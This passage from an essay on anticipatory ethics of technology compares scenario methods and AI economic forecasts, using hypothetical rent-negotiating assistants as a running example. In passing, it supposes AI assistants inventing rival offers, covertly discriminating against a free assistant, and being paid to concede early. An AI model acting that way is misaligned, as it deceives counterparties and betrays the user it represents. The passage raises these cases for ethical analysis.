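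In the identification stage, the ethicist uses Brey's checklist, which has four groups of values: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. She turns each value into a condition that the world could meet or fail to meet. Privacy, for example, becomes people's ability to control access to information about themselves. She then checks whether the technology threatens each condition. In the evaluation stage, she judges how serious and how likely each issue is and where values conflict. She may then recommend design changes, assign responsibilities or advise governments.

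For the rent assistants, the technology level raises questions of privacy and autonomy, since any software that acts for a user needs a good deal of information about her and makes some choices for her. The artifact level adds a more specific danger, because a negotiating assistant needs the highest rent its user would accept, and a landlord who obtained that figure could charge exactly that. The difference between richer and poorer tenants appears at the application level, where the ethicist specifies who the users are.

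She then has to say what distributive justice requires. If tenants of similar flats should pay similar rents whatever their income, the assistants have made the city less just, because the gap has grown from 70 to 100. If the poorest tenants need only be no worse off than before, the assistants meet that condition. Brey's procedure usefully requires her to state her condition openly, but it doesn't establish which condition is right.

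A checklist also covers only the issues someone has put on it. Brey's has no separate entry for honesty, so its users might not ask whether an assistant may invent a rival offer to get a lower rent. Brey admits that checklists are incomplete and recommends adding issues from published work, the people affected and the ethicist's own intuitions. But the procedure has no step for asking whether the values themselves will change as people get used to the technology.

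### Techno-moral scenarios

Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding built their 2010 method around such changes. They argued that a technology can alter how people interpret a value and how much weight they give it. For example, people might value privacy less in a society full of personal data, and their idea of responsibility might change once software helps them make most decisions. An ethicist who ignores this may judge a technology of 2040 by a morality that few people will still hold by then.

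The method used by Boenink and colleagues, as Brey summarises it, has three steps. The scenario writers first describe the technology and the "moral landscape" around it, meaning the current beliefs, practices and rules that bear on it. Next they work out the likely controversy, using a catalogue of arguments from past disputes about technology to list first the promises, then the objections, then the replies. Finally they judge which resolution of the dispute is most plausible. The result is a story in which the technology, the moral debate and the rules affect each other over time. Boenink and colleagues wrote one about molecular medicine and medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030.

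In the rent example, today's moral landscape includes the belief that haggling is fair, an agent's duty of loyalty to the client, and a mixed attitude to unequal representation. Many countries pay for a lawyer when a poor defendant faces prison, but not when a poor tenant wants a cheaper flat.

Most of the controversy comes from stock arguments. *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design*, a plan for a study in which members of the public discuss future health technologies, sets out typical claims of enthusiasts and sceptics. On justice, enthusiasts expect the benefits to trickle down to the whole of society, while sceptics answer that people in need will never benefit without political intervention. In the case of rents, the enthusiast would predict that today's expensive assistant will be free in three years. The sceptic would reply that richer tenants will have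 a better one by then, so the gap will persist. The enthusiast might then propose that the city provide a good assistant to everyone.

For the resolution, suppose the city does this in 2032 after a scandal about overcharged pensioners. By 2040, hardly anyone negotiates in person, and people have come to think a fair rent is whatever two certified assistants agree on. They see a tenant who bargains for herself much as they see someone who represents herself in court, and they blame her when she overpays.

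Someone using Brey's checklist would probably have missed that change in whom people blame. But the techno-moral method can overlook wrongs that nobody argues about. Suppose the expensive assistants learn to recognise the free one from its phrasing and hold out longer against it when one tenant sublets to another. No tenant could see this happening, so there might never be a controversy to predict. Brey makes this objection in general terms. He adds that public controversies can rest on mistakes about the technology, and that the method predicts how people will settle a dispute, which may not be how they ought to settle it.

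He is right that predicting what people will accept does not justify it. But predicting a controversy is a good way to find moral questions, even for an ethicist who ignores how it is predicted to end. For a set of scenarios, the method also needs to consider more than one ending. The city might instead never provide an assistant, and people could then come to see a large gap as normal, like the gap between expensive and cheap lawyers.

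### Sociotechnical speculative ethics

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used an approach they call "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because many of the assistants they discussed did not yet exist, and sociotechnical because an assistant's effects depend on users, companies and institutions as well as on the software.

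Specialists from many fields start by defining an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for them, in line with their expectations. They then widen the inquiry in stages, from the technology to its values, safety and possible misuse, then to its relationship with an individual user, and finally to a society in which very many people have an assistant. They analyze each topic at length and make recommendations for developers, researchers, governments and the public.

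Gabriel and colleagues also ask whose interests an assistant serves. They consider four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) and count it as a failure if the assistant unduly favours one at another's expense. For the rent assistants, this raises the possibility that landlords pay the developer of the free assistant to make it give in early. The final stage raises the question of what happens to rents when everyone's assistant bargains hard at once. However, this breadth takes dozens of authors, and the approach is less step-by-step than Brey's, so another team could not expect to get a similar list by following it. DeepMind's parent company, Google, also sells AI assistants, which is a reason to want other people's lists as well.

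### Letting users write the scenarios

All three procedures rely mainly on specialists, who may know little about the lives of the people affected. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 people in the United States to write the scenarios themselves.

Participants first answered questions about their gender, race, education, income and experience of discrimination, and about their interest in AI and use of chatbots. They then read a description of what personal chatbots can and cannot do, and wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters with a setting, characters and a plot that leads to some effect of the technology, good or bad. The instructions asked for creative, believable and plausible stories, and the researchers promised an extra $2 to whoever wrote the best 10% of stories. To keep participants from using chatbots to write the stories, the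 researchers disabled pasting and made participants confirm that they had worked without AI. Afterwards, participants explained why the effects in their stories mattered to them. This question partly serves the same purpose as Brey's checklist, except that the participants supply the values themselves.

The stories described a wide range of desirable and undesirable effects on individuals and society. Kieslich and colleagues recorded both common themes and rare ones, which may matter only to a small group. They found that the effects people anticipated varied with their social background and attitudes to AI. Earlier surveys they review found that men, younger people and people with more education or income tend to view AI more favourably, and that some of the groups most exposed to its harms engage with it least. A panel of volunteers who like AI might therefore never write the story of the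 tenant with the free assistant.

The study shows that this method can collect many moral concerns with few resources, but it gives weaker evidence of how common each concern is. Participants had just read that chatbots can be biased, inaccurate and bad for privacy, so stories about those problems may partly repeat the briefing. The sample is also small for comparing groups. With two equal groups and a theme that appears in about half of all the stories, the groups would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

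Kieslich later co-wrote the 2025 review by Barnett and colleagues, which found that participants rarely have real authority over the process. His own participants chose their stories and values, but the researchers chose the technology and interpreted the results.

### Nordmann's objection

Some philosophers think that much of this work should not happen at all. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked the ethics of his day for debating immortality and mind-reading machines that nobody knew how to build. His argument runs roughly as follows:

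1. Speculative ethics begins with a conditional claim: if a certain technology became possible, we would face a certain moral problem.
2. In the course of the discussion, the "if" drops out, and people treat the problem as one that demands attention now.
3. Nobody has shown in the meantime that the technology is likely.
4. Ethical attention is scarce, so whatever people spend on imagined problems is lost to real ones.
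5. Ethicists should therefore start from present technology and from the promises that people are making about the future, and should not assume that those promises will come true.

Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some enthusiasts, he argues, shorten this to the claim that anyone who opposes research into immortality is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

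Nordmann also shows how a trend can make the "if" disappear. Notes from a workshop on links between brains and computers reported that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. The notes said that at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure that the trend was real or at least highly plausible.

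Meanwhile, he says, ethicists were neglecting deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremors and severe depression. It was already changing patients' moods and raised the prospect of controlling people remotely. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) adds that ethicists of nanotechnology gave little attention to remote monitoring, though it was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

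Some of the ideas Nordmann criticised now look more plausible than he expected. The workshop's date was wrong, but in 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann also criticised Nick Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that people should consider human-level AI because nobody could rule it out within 50 years. The experts surveyed in 2026 thought AGI by 2050 a serious possibility. Their view doesn't refute Nordmann's objection to Bostrom's logic, because "nobody can rule it out" was a poor reason even if the conclusion was sensible. Nordmann also doubted immortality and molecular factories, and nobody has achieved either.

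### What speculation is worth

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, scientists would have no moral guidance on where to take their research, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She thought that asking how speculative a problem is distracts ethicists from asking what most deserves their effort, and that an unlikely outcome may deserve a lot of effort if it would be terrible.

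Suppose one technology has a 2% chance of harming ten million people and another will almost certainly harm 50,000. The first has an expected toll of 200,000 people, four times that of the second. If ethicists could do as much about one as the other, they should spend more time on the first.

Nordmann can answer that the 2% is a guess. At 0.2%, the expected toll would be 20,000 and the priorities would reverse. Under deep uncertainty, people who disagree about the figure have no agreed way to decide which problem comes first. But this doesn't justify ignoring the unlikely harm, since that amounts to treating its probability as zero. Roache's reply therefore seems right in principle, but it gives less practical guidance than the arithmetic suggests.

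The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nordmann welcomes far-fetched cases as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for predictions, and Nordmann and Rip concede that ethics has to speculate to some extent. They ask for "reality checks" on technological promises and for discussion of specific developments instead of grand visions. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School also suggests that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the conclusions should remain theoretical. By this standard, the rent example can show that two ideas of justice conflict, but not that a city should buy assistants for its tenants.

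### Matching the method to the maturity of the technology

A more recent proposal is to choose which questions to ask based on the technology's stage of development. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't know what it will do, but has become hard to change by the time they find out.

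She distinguishes "outcomes-oriented" ethics, which assesses a technology's possible consequences, from "meaning-oriented" ethics, which examines the visions and promises around it. Brey's procedure and techno-moral scenarios are both outcomes-oriented. A researcher taking the meaning-oriented approach to the rent assistants would ask who is promising "an expert negotiator for everyone", what they stand to gain, and why they see high rents as a bargaining problem rather than a shortage of flats.

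De Jong links both kinds to the nine technology readiness levels that NASA developed and the European Commission uses in its funding programmes.

| Readiness level | State of the technology | Suitable ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research up to a proof of concept | Mainly meaning-oriented |
| 4–6 | Testing and prototypes | Both kinds |
| 7–9 | Demonstration in real use, then sale | Mainly outcomes-oriented |

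Her test case is quantum technology. She places quantum computers at levels 1 to 3 and quantum sensors at level 4 or above. She finds that ethicists have mostly written about the consequences of the computers and neglected the sensors, which is the pattern Nordmann complained of. However, she allows a possible exception for severe risks. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects digital data, and governments are already preparing for this although no such machine exists. She leaves open exactly when such exceptions are justified.

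The exception might cover much of AI. The scale also works best if a technology moves up it slowly enough for ethicists and legislators to keep pace. A chatbot company can turn a prototype into a product with millions of users in months, while a tenancy law may take years. If the city waits until level 7 to study who loses from rent assistants, tenants may depend on them before the study is finished. If the technology develops slowly, waiting would do much less harm and the study would be better informed. The right time to start therefore depends on the scenario, which can't be inferred from the readiness level alone.

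### How far several scenarios answer Nordmann

Comparing scenarios can help people remember that each future is hypothetical. One column of the grid might describe a future in which assistants bargain very well, and another a future in which they remain unreliable and few people use them. The city can then look for a policy that does well in both, such as a rule that landlords must publish the rents they charge, without assuming that either future will happen. But this works only if the set includes futures in which the technology disappoints. Five scenarios about ever more powerful assistants would all take the technology's success for granted, which is the mistake Nordmann criticizes.

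Readers can also undo the benefit by judging every scenario too likely, as Tetlock's participants tended to, because they then in effect stop treating several scenarios as hypothetical.

Several scenarios also take more attention than one, which makes scarcity worse unless the planner is selective. She can save effort by studying the questions that recur in most columns, or those that bear on a decision she has to make this year. She could also use Nordmann's filter, which accepts extrapolations as reasonable when, for example, they underpin research that someone is currently paying for. Much speculation about AI passes that test. OpenAI's planned automated researcher is a present project that an ethicist can examine, whether or not it succeeds.

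### Judging future people by present values

Nordmann has a deeper objection, which adding more scenarios cannot remove. Evaluating the distant future requires a standard, and Nordmann finds fault with each candidate. A fixed human nature is historically implausible. Present values may mean little to people who live differently, and imposing them is paternalistic. Refusing to judge at all leaves no role for ethics. He proposes asking why we, with our present values, should accept a promised technology now.

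Judging by present values works for choices about what to fund or permit today, but a thirty-year treaty or a new kind of property right will bind people who had no say in it. If we use those people's predicted values instead, any technology that makes people approve of it will pass the test, regardless of how it does so. A company could justify almost any product by predicting that customers will get used to it.

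Some changes in moral opinion reflect learning. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation before the first such birth in 1978, and some predicted serious harm to the children. After millions of births, most of those fears have proved unfounded, and wide acceptance of the practice is partly a response to that evidence. By contrast, people who stop objecting to online tracking may only have found that they cannot avoid it, so their silence is much weaker evidence that tracking is acceptable.

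An ethicist can ask how the people in a scenario came to hold their views. Suppose that poorer tenants in 2045 consider the rent gap fair. If they had tried a free public assistant of equal quality and decided it wasn't worth the taxes, their opinion should count for a lot. It should count for much less if they had never been offered an alternative, or if their only advice about rents came from the companies that sell the better assistants.

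In each cell of the evaluation grid, the evaluator can record two verdicts, one based on present values and one based on the values people in that scenario would hold. If the verdicts agree, moral change does not affect the choice, but if they disagree, she has to argue for one of them. The same difficulty arises for hypothetical retrospection, a rule that tests a decision by whether it could be defended afterwards. For the rent assistants, the verdicts might agree about a landlord who secretly pays a tenant's assistant to give in, but disagree about whether a tenant who negotiates for herself deserves any sympathy when she overpays.

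## Who gets the income under each path

Nearly every cell of an evaluation grid needs to show whose income rises and whose falls, because a country can grow richer while most of its office workers lose pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out who would gain and lose in the United States by 2030 on three paths, labeled modest, substantial and extreme change.

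The paper comes from The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, a company that sells the AI whose effects the model describes. The team also used Anthropic's AI, Claude, as a research and writing assistant. A companion web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists 18 economists who commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The equations and inputs are public, however, and anyone can change the main inputs in an online tool. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

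### An economy made of tasks

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing contracts or drawing blood. One performance of a task, such as a single contract review, is an instance. Total output Y depends on how much of each instance gets done:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

In this formula, yᵢ is the output of instance i, ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

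Either labour or capital (machines, including the servers that run AI) can perform an instance, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The cost of an instance is the hourly wage or machine rent divided by the number of instances completed per hour. If a lawyer who earns $100 an hour reviews one contract an hour, a review costs $100. If an AI system rents for $128 an hour and takes half an hour, a review costs $64, so the firm uses the AI. But if servers become scarce and the rent rises to $210 an hour, the AI review costs $105 and the lawyer keeps the work.

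Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.5. If the price of a task falls by 10% and other prices stay the same, firms buy only about 5% more of it. If the price halves, they buy about 41% more and spend about 29% less on it. The money they save goes to tasks that AI has not made cheaper, such as wiring a building.

The elasticity also determines what happens to workers whom AI makes more productive. If software doubles the number of clients a bookkeeper can serve, bookkeeping gets cheaper and attracts more clients. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of clients rises by 41% and the number of bookkeepers falls by 29%. With an elasticity above 1, the number of bookkeepers would rise. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and some of Anthropic's reviewers questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all.

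### The five inputs and the job market

Five numbers describe AI in each scenario. In mid-2026, AI affects 14% of work (weighted by pay), and people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from data on how people use Claude, and the tenth is a judgement based partly on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
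|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation, not augmentation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 4%, 12% and 30% as the shares of all work done with AI. An example of a new human task is a nurse checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. A ratio of 0.5 is close to what the United States experienced between 1987 and 2017.

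The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which include management, the professions, sales and office work. The rest work in jobs such as construction, cleaning and transport. AI affects only cognitive tasks, so some cognitive workers have to find jobs in the other group.

Three frictions slow this move. First, an hour of job search outside one's own group achieves only as much as ten minutes within it in the modest scenario, which matches past data, and as much as two and a half minutes in the extreme scenario. Second, employers in the growing occupations take time to advertise new jobs. Third, cognitive pay closes only half of the gap to its new market level each year, so firms dismiss people they would have kept at lower pay.

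### The three scenarios in 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
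| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Most of these figures compare 2030 with an economy that keeps growing at 2% a year without AI. In the substantial scenario, cognitive wages are slightly lower than they would have been without AI, but higher than in 2026. In the extreme scenario, they are slightly lower than in 2026.

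Suppose the economy would produce 100 in 2030 without AI, with 60 going to labour and 40 to capital. In the extreme scenario it produces 132.4. Labour gets 45.2% of that, or 59.8, which is almost the same as without AI. Capital gets the remaining 72.6, about 81% more than the 40 it would get without AI. Owners of capital as a group therefore receive almost all of the increase in output.

Workers as a group break even, because other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Without AI, cognitive workers would have earned about 37 of the 60. They lose 31% of this, or nearly 12, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less.

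The large rise in other workers' pay depends partly on how hard it is for cognitive workers to change jobs. Demand for electricians grows with the economy, but few accountants can become electricians by 2030, so electricians become scarce. In the model's long run, once workers have finished changing jobs, both groups earn the same wage. Effective retraining would help the accountants but reduce the electricians' gains somewhat, so both groups belong in the grid.

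A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would bring cognitive workers' income back to its no-AI level. Korinek and colleagues say this would leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. By their own figures, the gain would be larger, at roughly 50%, because everyone else in the example would have about 95 instead of 63. They also note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent. Whether governments should redistribute the gains or steer the technology so that fewer people need compensation is a separate question.

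Some people receive both labour and capital income. An accountant with a large pension fund would recover some of her lost wages through the fund's shares, while one with no savings would recover nothing. The model does not include data on who owns capital, so the grid needs another source for that.

### Why owners gain first

When AI reduces the cost of producing something, the saving has to go to somebody. In a competitive economy with only labour and capital, it raises either wages or the rental price of machines. If labour starts with 60% of income and capital with 40%, then for small changes:

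0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in rental price = 0.6 × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

In the substantial scenario, people do 12% of work with AI and the gain is 0.45 (the logarithm of a 57% rise in productivity). The right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. The rental price rises by 4.6%, which accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.2 percentage points, so wages rise by only about 2%. If the rental price didn't change, wages would rise by about 5.4%.

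The rental price of capital rises because automated work needs machines. Similarly, when jobs arrive in a city faster than builders can put up flats, landlords can charge more for the flats they already own until the builders catch up. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% by which the rental price exceeds its no-AI level. This elasticity of capital supply largely determines who benefits.

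In the model's long run, high returns attract investment until machines are plentiful and their rental price falls back to the cost of building, maintaining and financing them. Owners then earn their usual return of 6.5% a year. AI does not increase the number of workers, so labour stays scarce and the whole productivity gain goes to wages.

If the supply of capital were unlimited in the extreme scenario, average wages in 2030 would be 30% above the no-AI path, but the labour share would still be only 49%, down from 60%. Capital income would rise by about 82%, almost the same as in the main version, but the whole rise would come from having 82% more capital, with each unit earning the ordinary return. In the main version, there is 56% more capital and each unit earns more. Part of the extra income there rewards people who happened to own machines when they became scarce, whereas with unlimited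 supply it pays people to save and invest more. Anyone who thinks owners deserve a return for saving, but not for luck, has reason to judge the two cases differently.

The long run may also come too late for many affected people. Korinek and colleagues took their approach to capital from earlier work in which the economy takes decades to settle. An accountant who loses her job at 55 may retire before wages catch up. The long-run result assumes that people still have tasks AI cannot do and that firms compete. If one company controlled the only good AI for contract review, it could charge $99 for a review that costs it $64, and clients would save $1.

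### When the assumptions change

Korinek and colleagues reran the model with different speeds of capital supply. In the extreme scenario, whether workers gain on average depends on that speed.

| Extreme scenario in 2030, by elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main version) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
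| Yearly net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

In the substantial scenario, the average wage rises 2.1% with an elasticity of 3 but falls 1.6% with an elasticity of 1. The finding that average wages rise on all three paths therefore depends on choosing 3, which is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend this value by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing capacity and that companies can build it in a year or two. The argument is fair for servers, but a shortage of electricity or chips would move the economy towards the first column.

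They also varied how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive pay falls 42% below its no-AI path, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. With very rigid wages, pay ends up 2.8% above that path, but 24% are unemployed. Flexible wages spread the loss over all cognitive workers, while rigid wages put most of it on about a quarter of them. People who care most about the worst-off may prefer flexible wages, unless the lower pay would itself push many families into poverty. Average wages rise by 1.6% with flexible wages and 11.9% with rigid ones, so the average would be a poor guide to how the losses are shared.

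A less capable AI can also be worse for workers than a very capable one. Suppose AI reviews a contract for $95 instead of the lawyer's $100. The client saves only $5, but $95 that used to be wages now goes to the owners of machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues tested a mixed case that keeps the substantial scenario's capability, use and productivity gains. It assumes 90% automation, no new tasks and an elasticity of capital supply of 1, and makes changing occupation as hard as in the extreme scenario. GDP rises by 7.2%, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

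The choice of scenarios matters because in the mixed case, most of the distribution problem remains but most of the money to solve it doesn't arrive. Five inputs with three values each allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the main results cover only the three in which all the inputs become more extreme together. A reader of the main table could therefore easily conclude that faster progress always brings both a bigger distribution problem and more money to solve it.

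### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out catastrophic risks, recessions, financial crises and the spiral in which people who lose their jobs spend less and cause further layoffs. It also leaves out politics, though voters might block data centres or tax their owners. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* quotes Peter McCrory, one of the team, as saying that people have some agency over which future happens. The scenarios therefore depend partly on the government's own laws and taxes, so as columns of a grid they have the same drawback as the Tool AI pathway.

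The model also leaves out advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Robots that could wire a building would end the shortage of electricians that raises their pay in the extreme scenario. Even without robots, that pay rise is uncertain. At a 2025 workshop of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Ioana Marinescu presented a model in which AI pushes people into physical work. In her model, wages rise at first but can fall later if too many workers move into industries with a fixed amount of equipment.

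Everyone in the same group earns the same wage, so a cashier counts the same as a surgeon. Someone who changes group gets the new wage at once. In past layoffs, displaced workers who found new jobs typically lost 10 to 20% of their pay. Research by David Autor and Neil Thompson suggests that the differences within a group can be large. If technology takes over the expert part of a job, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers, more people can do the job and its pay stagnates or falls. If it takes over the simple part, as software does for proofreaders, the remaining work needs more expertise and pays more, but fewer people can do it.

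AI barely speeds up invention in the model. Research gets a fixed share of GDP on top of its usual upward trend, so AI enlarges the research budget only as fast as it enlarges the economy. By 2030, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is 0.6% larger than without AI, so the model can't produce the runaway research of *AI 2027*, although Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with that story. More than one reviewer thought the model may underestimate AI's effect on invention. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated what is already visible.

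The model's starting labour share, a conventional 60%, is also open to question, because Axios reports that the US share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. Definitions vary, so the change in the share under each scenario is more informative than its level.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI will do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a worker who loses her job to AI will take to find one in a new occupation. They then put the answers into the model, rather than asking people to forecast wages or GDP.

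The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for 40% of what it can do, with automation making up about half of that use, and expects displaced workers to take about eight months to find a new occupation. Opinions differ widely. 39% expect AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40% think it never will. About 30% expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expect it to at least halve the time those tasks take.

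The median result across respondents is a GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path (Anthropic's web page rounds this up to 10%) and unemployment of 4.6%. These figures are close to the substantial scenario's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030, partly because Morning Consult asked some respondents about 2027 instead. Korinek and colleagues also used the substantial scenario's values for inputs the survey did not cover, such as the number of new tasks, which pulls the results towards that scenario.

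People also seem to think AI will be able to do less of their own work than of cognitive work in general. Respondents in cognitive occupations said AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27% of their own working hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71% of cognitive work. They may know their own jobs better than the survey's list describes them, or they may be too optimistic. If they are too optimistic, many will save and retrain less than their own general forecast would justify.

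### Acemoglu's lower estimates

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses similar reasoning but reaches a much smaller number. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain across the economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the corresponding rise in GDP as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

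The same theorem gives almost the same result in the modest scenario. Labour's 60% share, times the 4% of work done with AI, times a gain of 0.30, is about 0.7%. The modest scenario therefore differs from Acemoglu's estimate mainly in timing and inputs, reaching by 2030 roughly what he expects after ten years. MIT Sloan reports that he assumed firms could profitably use AI for only about 5% of tasks within the decade. Korinek and colleagues already put the share of work done with AI at 1.4% in mid-2026. The two measures differ, but if AI use keeps spreading at anything like that rate, 5% will be too low.

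Other forecasts are also modest. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with a warning that data on AI's early effects are limited.

Even small gains may be divided unfairly. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income, as it does in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. He expects AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are more equal across demographic groups, but he finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality in pay. He also shows that AI can increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers better at certain tasks. Some of the new tasks AI creates may be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Their output would still count towards GDP, so an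 evaluator should check what people are producing before entering GDP in the grid as a benefit.

### Gains between countries and generations

All of these estimates are for the United States. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) takes a global view. It reports on the IMF workshop of December 2025, where around 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts discussed two scenarios for the following five years. In both, AI becomes able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, and only its adoption differs. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. In the runaway scenario, AI spreads quickly through the whole economy.

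The results are informed opinions without numbers and represent the views of the note's writers, not the IMF's official position. They are also not fully independent of Anthropic's model, because Korinek co-organised the workshop as head of a research initiative at the University of Virginia.

Participants expected every group of countries to grow faster with AI, but they expected rich countries to gain most in both scenarios, particularly the United States, where the main AI companies are based. Runaway diffusion could make matters worse for some poorer countries. Cheap robots would let companies move factories back to rich countries, making it harder for poor countries to escape poverty by exporting goods made with cheap labour, as many have done. Capital would move to places with reliable electricity, good data access and clear rules. Rich countries would also need fewer migrant workers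 and might restrict immigration further. In the baseline scenario, slower automation would preserve more of these export and migration opportunities for longer.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* reports a separate IMF forecast that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending on how fast countries adopt it and how well they prepare. Over five years, that would total about 0.5% to 4%.

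Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on their access to it than on their capacity to use new knowledge productively. A technology can spread widely without bringing countries' productivity closer together. For example, a free AI tutor might reach every village with a phone signal and still do little for a farmer who has no credit to buy the fertiliser it recommends. If they are right, a grid should not treat fast diffusion as a measure of fair division between countries.

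In the baseline scenario, licences, unions and political influence protect older workers, so younger and less experienced ones are at greater risk of losing their jobs. Younger workers may adapt more easily to new kinds of work, but some become discouraged and stop looking. Barhoumi and colleagues do not give a similar breakdown by age for the runaway scenario, but they say that when adoption is rapid, displacement mainly harms people who already have jobs and debts. This suggests that faster diffusion would shift more of the burden to mid-career workers with mortgages.

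The bookkeepers' slow path follows the baseline pattern. Its losers include young people whom nobody hires, and insurance against dismissal would pay them nothing.

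## What experts expect when the scenario is fixed

Korinek and colleagues fixed what AI can do by 2030 and used a model to estimate wages and jobs. Another way to fill in an evaluation grid is to fix the scenario and ask people what they think would happen. This also helps explain why published forecasts differ so much. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. Forecasters could differ this much because they disagree about AI itself or about what the same AI would do to the economy.

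### Conditional elicitation

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect 10% of bookkeepers to lose their jobs by 2032. Ana sees only a 20% chance that software will be good enough to replace them, but thinks half would lose their jobs if it were (20% × 50% = 10%). Ben sees an 80% chance, but thinks only one in eight would, because small firms are slow to change (80% × 12.5% = 10%). Someone who asked only for their overall forecasts would think they agree. But if the software does become good enough, Ana will want emergency aid for bookkeepers and Ben won't.

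Conditional elicitation reveals such differences. Each person gives a probability for each scenario and separately forecasts the outcome if that scenario happens.

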